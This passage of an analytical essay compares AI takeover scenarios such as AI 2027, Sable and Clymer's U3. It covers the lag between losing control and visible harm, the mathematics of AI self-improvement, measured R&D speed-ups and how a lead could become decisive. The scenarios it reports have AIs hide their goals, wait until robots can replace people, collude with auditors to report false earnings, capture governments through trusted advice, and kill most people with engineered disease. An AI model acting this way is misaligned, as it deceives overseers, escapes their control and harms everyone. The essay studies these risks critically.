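- **2030.** The robot economy fills its zones and parts of the ocean, then expands for about three months into land where people live. In mid-2030 the AI uses biological weapons, and most people die within hours.

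In this period, the AIs' goals are almost the only secret. People know that the robots could overpower them, but they trust the AI more with each week that this doesn't happen. Those who warned of disaster are mocked. A long lag doesn't necessarily give people a better chance of noticing what has gone wrong, because in this scenario the evidence appears to get more reassuring as the harm approaches.

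In AI 2027, people's real chance to prevent the takeover comes between September and December 2027. The warning signs become public in those months, and the oversight committee could vote to slow down, as it does in the scenario's other ending.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, discussed the thirty months in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He put the point of no return at about the end of 2027 and said that the group had no strong view on how long the AIs would then wait, and had not thought much about the exact timing. In the story, the AIs wait until they are sure they can survive without people, which depends on how fast robots can build more robots. The AI Futures Project has the zones' economy doubling in a year or less, but considers it possible that the doubling time could eventually fall to a few weeks. An AI that waited for five doublings would wait five years at one doubling per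 year, and under four months at one every three weeks.

Lifland also put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, and said that many of the co-authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. Without the killings, it is unclear what the first unmistakable harm would be. People would live comfortably but without power, and some might never agree that anything had gone wrong, so the time between losing control and visible harm would have no definite end.

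### The scenarios side by side

The lags in this table depend on the date of commitment, which often takes some interpretation.

| Scenario | Takeoff | Lag | What people can see before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern's story | About a week | About 4 days; a month to mass death | Strange trades, a botnet, an attack on a laboratory |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | About 3 years, with a sudden jump at the end | Up to about 6 months; 3 years to extinction | Very little; later an epidemic with a false explanation |
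| Clymer's U3 | Under 2 years | Well under 2 years | Worries about the AI's unreadable reasoning |
| AI Futures Project's race ending | About 9 months | About 2.5 years | A leaked warning, then robots, weapons and prosperity |
| Bostrom's phases | Probably minutes to a few years | Not given | Nothing, if the preparation succeeds |
| Yudkowsky's sudden strike | Not given | Not given; the harm takes seconds | Nothing |

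A longer takeoff does not always come with a longer lag. The race ending has one of the shorter takeoffs and the longest lag. Sable has the longest takeoff of the dated scenarios, but most of that takeoff comes after the first mass deaths.

### What each speed requires of people

The speed of a takeover greatly affects what else a writer has to assume. In the version that most readers remember from *Superintelligence*, a single AI becomes superintelligent very quickly in a world much like the present one. People need to make only one or two mistakes, building it and perhaps releasing it. Nobody has time to correct anything afterwards, so it hardly matters how well companies fix faults or how fiercely they compete. The writer instead has to assume that the AI can go from almost nothing to defeating everyone.

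If events take years, the AI can be much weaker. People give it power by installing it in companies, police forces and factories, so it already has machines and money when it turns against them. But the writer then has to explain why so many people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often after accidents. The usual explanation is competition. In Andrew Critch's "Production Web", automated companies put output above everything else, and nobody stops them because they make so much money and have so much influence over regulators, even though people can see that humans are losing control. Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" needs less competitive pressure to explain why deployment continues, because one version has few visible disasters for people to ignore.

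A slow scenario also requires quick fixes to be moderately effective. In another of Christiano's stories, an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report false earnings. There would be no takeover if engineers could reliably fix that sort of fault, but if their fixes failed immediately, the accidents would get worse and governments might ban the technology. The scenario therefore depends on quite a specific condition, that the fixes work well enough to keep everyone confident and then stop working when the systems are too powerful to remove.

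These assumptions can partly replace one another. An extremely capable AI can defeat even sensible institutions, but a less capable one can take over only if institutions are reckless. A takeover could therefore still happen without a sudden improvement in AI, if people went on deploying dangerous systems for years. Historians and political scientists are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether people would do that.

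Even after a fast takeoff, the harm can come gradually. In Critch's "Flash Economy", several AI systems become superintelligent within months and divide the world's industries among themselves. In the first year, much of humanity gets free housing and food. By the second year, people depend on the AI systems and can no longer resist them. Water, farmland and breathable air begin to run out only later.

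AI 2027 depends on both fast AI progress and political decisions. Its AI improves within a year, but the plot also relies on a race with China to explain the 6–4 vote, and on officials handing over authority that would have been risky for the AI to seize. Events could happen as described only if the scenario is roughly right about both the speed and the politics.

### What a scenario can and cannot establish

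Writing a scenario is a good way to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent. In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, which is enough to make its AI safe. According to Lifland, the group wanted an ending that would still go well if safety took much longer. They tried for some time to write one but couldn't make the international politics believable. Their failure identifies the difficulty with a longer slowdown but doesn't prove that one is impossible, and a critic can now try to write a believable version.

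Lifland explained that the group tried to choose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and then filled in details they knew to be individually unlikely. They put the chance of the AI ending up with the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story depends on ten independent details and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent.

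Choosing the most likely event at every step causes the opposite problem, because the story can be believable but too calm to be a good forecast. Suppose that in any month there is a 3 per cent chance of something extraordinary. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would describe thirty uneventful months, yet the chance of at least one extraordinary event in that time is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. Lifland thought in retrospect that the group had probably included too few strange events.

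Some features of a scenario result from how it was written. The AI Futures Project wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the result and began again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Even so, Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the group made few changes to the story's dates because each would have required a great deal of rewriting. The group also kept OpenBrain's clear lead because changing it would have affected everything else. One company had seemed to be ahead when they started writing in early 2024, but the race looked closer by the time they published.

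Yudkowsky and Soares had a different reason for their timing. They chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself and gone straight from the first night to superintelligence, which they thought was possible in reality but less believable in a story. Sable's three years are therefore meant to help readers follow and believe the story, and should not be used as an estimate.

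Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the details of the book's scenario don't matter. The study guide reports that they present only the ending as a prediction, and compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which you can't foresee its moves but can foresee that you will lose. The comparison is fair if a contest takes place and the AI is that much stronger, but critics dispute both points. Even if it is fair, it doesn't help with timing, because you can know who will win a chess game without knowing how many moves it will last.

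MIRI more modestly claims that scenarios can show that a type of event is possible and set a rough lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. If a convincing scenario shows that an AI could cause catastrophe within a month of escaping, nobody can safely assume that it would take longer, but the scenario doesn't rule out a shorter time. It also leaves open whether a real AI would have those abilities and whether it would choose to use them so soon.

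Agreement between the scenarios also adds little evidence. Sable, U3 and the AIs of AI 2027 all conceal their aims and use engineered disease, but the writers belong to a small community and read one another's work. Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, used to do research at MIRI. There is also a selection effect, because a writer who sets out to describe a takeover won't write a story in which the September warning is enough to prevent it.

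## How fast capability could grow once AI does the research

In both AI 2027 and Clymer's U3 story, AI becomes superintelligent within months because it has taken over the work of improving AI. This creates a *software feedback loop*, in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI is better at finding further improvements. The loop doesn't need new chips or factories, so in principle it could run very fast. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and progress speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the problems get harder.

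### The growth equation

A standard economic model of research makes this comparison exact. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much a company's AI can do with a given stock of chips, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ / *A*^β.

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort makes software improve twice as fast; if λ is lower, some of the extra effort duplicates what others are doing. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software gets better.

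While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, *R* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If research effort rises in proportion to *A*, the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Doubling research effort raises the growth rate of software, and *r* is the number of times software can then double before growth falls back to its original rate. If *r* is above 1, doubling the number of AI researchers more than doubles software, which in turn more than doubles the number of researchers.

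If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of software takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. An infinite number of doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, so the software level in the model becomes infinite within that time. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress never stops but keeps slowing down. The table gives the times if the first doubling takes three months.

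| λ (with β = 1) | *r* | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 15 months | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 months | 40 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. That takes a year and a half in the first case and five years in the last. Software can't improve without limit, so runaway growth must eventually end, but it could pass superintelligence first. The slowing case could also reach superintelligence if that takes only a few doublings.

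### Estimates of *r*

The exponents are hard to measure, and small errors matter a great deal near the threshold. Two estimates by the same group fall on opposite sides of it. Both track doublings of *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up research. In the April 2025 takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, has a median of 1.2 times. With β = 1, those figures correspond to an *r* of about 1.5 and 0.74. The conversion is rough because it treats doublings of uplift as doublings of software.

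The later estimate depends on *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In 38 per cent of the AI Futures Project's simulations, improvements in taste alone, with no better coding and no extra chips, made each doubling quicker than the last. In 17 per cent, the doublings sped up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast. Most of the change since April came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The group based this estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range of ability on other tasks, which is only indirect evidence about taste.

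Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, instead used the historical trend in how efficiently AI reaches a fixed level of performance. This trend misses improvements that raise the best achievable performance, so they adjusted their estimates upward. Both methods extrapolate from a period when people did most of the research. I don't think anyone can yet say with confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

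### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

The main objection to runaway growth in AI capability is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests require chips, which AI cannot produce just by improving its own software. A company with a million AI researchers and no additional chips might generate good ideas much faster than it could test them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour would make progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about 13 times as fast.

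This can turn the runaway case into the slowing one. Suppose someone estimated λ = 1.2 from years in which companies added researchers and chips at the same rate. If the chips then stop growing, only the labour share of that return remains, and the effective λ falls to 0.55 × 1.2 = 0.66. Each doubling then takes about 1.27 times as long as the last. On these assumptions, progress would accelerate only if the original *r* exceeded about 1.8.

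One reply is that better taste gets more out of each experiment. A researcher who can tell in advance which nine of ten experiments will fail needs a tenth of the chips. The AI Futures Project therefore expects taste to drive any runaway, and better coding to matter less as experiments become the constraint. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to kinds of research that need fewer chips. The supply of chips will also keep growing during a takeoff, and AI might speed up their design and production, though Lifland notes that hardware takes longer to improve than software.

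These replies show that a fast takeoff is possible, but not that it is likely. Taste can reduce the number of failed experiments, but a large training run takes a long time even when researchers know it will work. The objection should also get stronger as AI speeds up research, because the supply of AI labour grows faster than the supply of chips. A laboratory that sees no bottleneck when AI has doubled its pace could still hit one at ten times the pace.

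### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's simulation combines the feedback loop with a growing supply of chips and a forecast of when the loop will start. It has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** AI improves until it reaches the *automated coder*, a system that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The original version dated this by extrapolating AI's *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people.
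2. **Automating taste.** Faster coding speeds up experiments, and AI's judgement improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. Human researchers are then obsolete.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI continues to improve itself, either reaching superintelligence within months or slowing down until more chips arrive.

In the model, an AI is superintelligent when, at virtually every cognitive task, its lead over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They say only some of those values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

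In a December 2025 simulation using Lifland's parameter values, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year in 26 per cent of runs and in under three years in 43 per cent. The median run took about five years. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy.

The December model also put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, in large part because it corrected an error. The older model inadvertently treated software progress as never getting harder, which amounts to setting β to zero. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, the speed of progress would permanently double.

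The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI's time horizon had been growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

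The group's next update added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs to all of them, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

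In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of about ten years, or a bit more. Lifland's median dates for the two milestones, roughly 2032 and 2036, are four years apart. The two-year and four-year figures can both be right, because the median of a gap need not equal the gap between two medians when the distributions have long tails.

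The two-year figure dates from early 2026, and the later update includes changes that point to both slower and faster takeoffs. The simulation now includes the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But new evidence led Lifland to expect research taste to improve faster, and Lifland still expected a quicker takeoff than the simulation gave. A third forecaster in the group gave a 25 per cent chance that unknown delays would make any takeoff last at least six months. Two years remains a reasonable summary of Lifland's view at the time, but it doesn't show the range. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deciding to slow it down.

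### What the laboratories have measured

By the autumn of 2026, the early part of the loop had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. AI companies have commercial reasons to describe their progress as fast, though Amodei was arguing that they should slow down.

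Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thought was somewhat too high.

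Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Direct tests of research skill show large gains on well-defined tasks. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 the best result averaged about 3 times the original speed, and by April 2026 it was 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed the experiments, but people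 chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Research taste, the ability to choose what to work on, is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued a wrong approach and had its models suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic had selected human mistakes, so this does not show that AI has better taste than researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, because the AI Futures Project expects taste to determine the speed of a takeoff.

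The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

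A doubling of overall progress may imply a much larger effect on researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used for training. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
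2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, keeping up the pace might take about 10 times the labour.

Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times, which fits. But a few months earlier, Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2 times, and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 times for research labour as a whole. Either uplift rose extraordinarily fast, or at least one of these methods is badly wrong.

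Tadepalli's objection applies to the second step. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and accounting for those chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but chips for experiments are a separate input. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress through labour alone takes about 7 times as much labour. If experimental compute grows by the same factor as labour, tripling both is enough.

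Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But if much of the acceleration came from extra chips, continuing it would take still more chips, which a company can't produce just by improving its software.

Other results suggest that AI is still far from running the whole process. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 leading models on 45 AI research tasks. Each score is the share of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible result that the model closed. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 per cent, and no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of building a model. Yi and Gosai conclude that AI cannot yet improve itself recursively. The scoring is strict, because the best possible result might be perfect accuracy, which human researchers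 might not reach either. Still, we would expect weakness at pre-training if AI speeds up many parts of research but cannot yet do all of it.

The abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they grow, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One new method is to give people the same task with different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, making a training script run faster, but it didn't rely on participants' impressions of their own productivity.

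Even people with inside access may recognise a threshold only after AI has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

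### What a fast takeoff does to the lag

A fast takeoff leaves people less time before commitment. In the runaway case in the first table, software improves as much in the last six months as it did in the year before. A six-month safety review would span about two doublings at the start and five at the end, so by the time a review at the end finished, the company might be using an AI 32 times better than the one under review. Policies that slow the loop can lengthen this run-up, though perhaps not by much. Gould and Bostock calculate that making companies wait 60 days before using each new model for research would delay ASI by about four months (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

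The growth equation describes software and doesn't cover what happens after commitment. The time until visible harm also depends on what an AI still needs from people and whether it gains anything by waiting. In AI 2027's race ending, a nine-month takeoff is followed by a lag of two and a half years before visible harm.

A faster takeoff could even make the lag longer. Suppose an AI needs human workers until 2035, when robots can run the power stations and chip factories. If software improves so fast that people lose control in 2029, the AI has a reason to stay friendly for six years. If it improves slowly and people lose control in 2034, the AI has to wait only one year. These dates are invented. A superintelligence would probably develop the robots sooner, which would shorten the first lag by an amount that we can't work out from *r*.

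## How a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead. Fast progress gives nobody power over the rest of the world if everyone's AI improves equally fast, but it does make a lead of a given number of months a larger advantage.

### What a two-month lead is worth

By September 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's software is improving about 50 times faster than normal. At that speed, a two-month lead amounts to 100 months of ordinary progress, or a little over eight years.

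The multiplier applies only to software. In the scenario, better software used to account for about half of AI progress and more chips for the other half, and the supply of chips still grows at its usual rate. Counting both software and chips cuts the value of a lead almost in half when software is improving quickly.

| Speed of software progress | Two-month lead in software alone | Two-month lead in AI overall |
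|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 months | 2 months |
| 10 times normal | 1.7 years | 11 months |
| 25 times normal | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 50 times normal | 8.3 years | 4.3 years |

The table is also calculated as if the leader had kept up its present speed for the whole two months. In August, when the Chinese project is two months behind, OpenBrain's software is improving at 25 times the normal speed, but in June it was improving at only 10 times. If the speed averaged about 17 times normal over those two months, the gap equals just under three years of software progress at the normal speed.

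A rival with fewer chips may fall further behind even if it has the same ideas. The Chinese project has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and does research about half as fast. The American government has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of trailing American companies, which would raise its share to 50 per cent and could widen its lead without any new discovery.

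Theft can shorten a lead much faster than research can. In February, Chinese agents copy OpenBrain's best model in under two hours. Many of the company's research secrets are even harder to protect than the model because they are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Russia also steals some of these secrets but has little use for them because it has no large AI project.

These leads are fictional, and real ones are hard to measure from outside because the most important model, the one doing the research, may not have been released. In the story, trailing American companies release AIs in July 2027 that are almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain has not released its two newest models, so until it responds with a release, someone comparing products might think the others had caught up.

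The leader must also turn its knowledge into something that can defeat an opponent. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reviews the usual objections: a new weapon may need physical experiments and large amounts of power, it may not work when first used, and armed forces take time to adopt it. Suppose a weapon takes 18 months to develop and build, and a rival two months behind follows the same path. The leader has the weapon to itself for only two months, even if its software was eight years ahead by ordinary standards. The leader must win in that time or use it to slow the rival down.

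### Decisive advantage in a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could pull far enough ahead to take over, even without a sudden jump in AI. Many people expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with rivals growing steadily and copying one another. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's version of this view, in which the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

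Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought that the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years is equivalent to a 30-year lead. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo therefore put the chance that a single AI project could take over at 30 per cent or more, even in Christiano's slow takeoff.

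The leading project can stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Rivals may try to steal these discoveries, but Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than research, because spying still depends on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but a company has far fewer people to watch than an economy does.

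Kokotajlo imagined a leader whose one-year head start shrinks to six months, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, which is Christiano's range, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster, in the upper part of that range, for six months to match a 30-year lead.

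The 30-year figure is also doubtful. Critics replied that the Germany of 1939, placed in 1910, would have run out of fuel because the older economy could not have supplied its tanks. Kokotajlo thought it would have conquered western Europe before that happened and rebuilt its industry there. The United States had roughly a 30-year technological lead in Afghanistan and still lost politically. An AI company also starts out much smaller than a great power. A project spending a billion dollars a year, which was a lot in 2019, would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy, while a great power might need to double only three times.

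Christiano objected that a project that keeps its discoveries secret instead of selling them gives up income that its rivals can spend on chips and research. In a booming economy, its backers may soon be poor compared with everyone else's. But a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and a government can pay for secret research out of taxes. According to Kokotajlo's follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. He and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether something as small as a company could do it.

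### Why leads shrink when everyone speeds up

In the *Review*, Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Neither Christiano nor the other critics had noticed this mistake.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so they are three years behind. If public research then becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300-idea lead amounts to less than four months.

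The result is different if every project keeps all its ideas secret and progresses in proportion to the ideas it has. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, a three-year lead remains three years, but it becomes worth 30 years of ordinary progress when research is ten times faster. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lead in time shrinks greatly, like the gap in seconds between the cars when a strong wind pushes both.

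The same correction applies to the arithmetic from AI 2027. A two-month lead amounts to eight years of progress only if the leader has made eight years' worth of discoveries that its rivals lack. That would be implausible for a company relying mostly on published research, but it is more plausible for one whose own AI does the research, because most of the progress then happens inside the company. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company.

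The correction doesn't settle how large a lead has to be. A commenter suggested that the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that a model based on this would probably be better. Under that model, faster public research would neither create nor destroy a decisive advantage in the example with 300 secret ideas. Kokotajlo still thought such an advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions, because research may speed up more than spying does.

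### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo also cites the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can defeat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with perhaps one soldier for every thousand in the Aztec capital, and ruled the region about three years later. Francisco Pizarro did much the same in Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, captured ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better weapons and much more experience of conquest, which helped them choose allies and judge when they could break a promise.

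The usual objection is that disease accounts for much of the conquistadors' success. *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, gives the smallpox that swept through the Aztec capital in 1521 as much weight as military resources and strategy. A world-history textbook from Macmillan reports that historians emphasise a combination of causes, including the conquistadors' audacity and military superiority. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even after losing nine-tenths of its strength, an empire would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. But an epidemic can also destroy a chain of command, leaving the survivors unable to use their remaining strength.

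*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the conquistadors to make almost the opposite point, that the only country with superintelligence could overpower its rivals as completely as the Spanish overpowered the Aztecs. If the Spanish advantage was overwhelming, the conquest is little evidence of what an AI with a modest lead could do. Afonso's case is better evidence for Kokotajlo's claim, because the Portuguese had roughly the same technology as their opponents.

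The cases also leave out societies that faced a similar gap and adapted. Japan was far behind the Western powers in the 1850s, yet it modernised its army and economy without being conquered, though it had decades to do so. History supports the idea that a small force can win by exploiting divisions before its opponents understand what it is doing, but we can't infer from it how often an AI would find such an opening.

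### Nuclear weapons as an obstacle

Unlike the Aztecs, a country with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy an attacker even after losing most of a war, provided some of its weapons survive the first strike. In November 2025, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace about whether AI could remove this threat. In principle, AI could do so by helping an attacker destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and their forces, or intercept the missiles it fires in reply.

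Lalwani and Winter-Levy think all of these would remain very hard. Submarines are the clearest case. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the other side could respond with jamming and decoys, many of them cheap.

An attacker would also need to be nearly certain of destroying every submarine. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so a leader would have to risk the country's survival on an AI's estimate of its own accuracy.

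Political restraint can also keep a country from using its advantage. The United States had a nuclear monopoly after the Second World War but did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. Pimpale notes that several senior officers wanted a preventive war, and that Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of deaths. Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly be willing to use it, whereas Bostrom's definition requires only the ability.

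A faster takeoff weakens these obstacles without removing them. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than states can protect their weapons. If it does, one side may be exposed for periods. Rivals would see a huge network of ocean sensors or missile defences and have time to respond. But they might not notice if a country used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collected. Even then, its armed forces would have to test the system and plan around it, which usually takes much longer than the technical breakthrough.

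Most of this reasoning concerns governments. An AI with hostile aims might not care about public opinion or the deaths of millions of people, but the threat of retaliation could still restrain it for as long as it needed power stations and data centres to run. It might also be more willing than a president to trust its own calculations, and perhaps more justified in doing so.

### Taking over without a battle

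Nuclear weapons do little to protect a government from its own advisers. In the *Review*, Kokotajlo says the scenario to worry about is one in which AIs gain control of the company that built or bought them, and the company then gains control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps dirty tricks. Robert Clive's conquest of Bengal for the East India Company is a closer precedent than Cortés's conquest of Mexico. Clive persuaded the commander of the ruler's army to change sides, and the East India Company later collected the region's taxes.

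This route depends on how far the AI's abilities exceed those of the people it has to persuade, and on whether anyone is checking its advice. It requires neither new weapons nor a large lead over every other AI. In AI 2027, the American nuclear arsenal is no obstacle to Agent-5, because the officials who control the arsenal already rely on Agent-5. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slower version in which people give up control without any AI seizing it. Companies and armies hand AI systems one decision after another because a competitor has done so, until no one is willing to accept the consequences of switching the systems off.

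Political influence has its own limits, because other advisers, journalists and foreign governments can contradict an AI, and institutions may take years to change even when their leaders are convinced. There is also no good way to estimate how persuasive an AI would have to be. So although military strength is the wrong test for some takeovers, political takeovers would not necessarily be easy.

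Cyber operations need no new factories, so they could turn a lead in software into usable power much sooner than new weapons could. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard them as probably the most plausible way to prevent a nuclear response, since a deep bunker doesn't protect the networks that connect it to the weapons. But an attacker can't test a cyberattack on the full target beforehand, and a partial failure could start the war the attack was meant to prevent.

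Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that remain useful after others learn of them from those that work only in secret. A country can announce the first kind and get its way by threat, perhaps without fighting. Threatening to use the second kind gains nothing, because opponents would take precautions. People may therefore see nothing until the attack begins, and the time between commitment and visible harm could be little longer than the attack takes to prepare.

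### Could an AI kill everyone?

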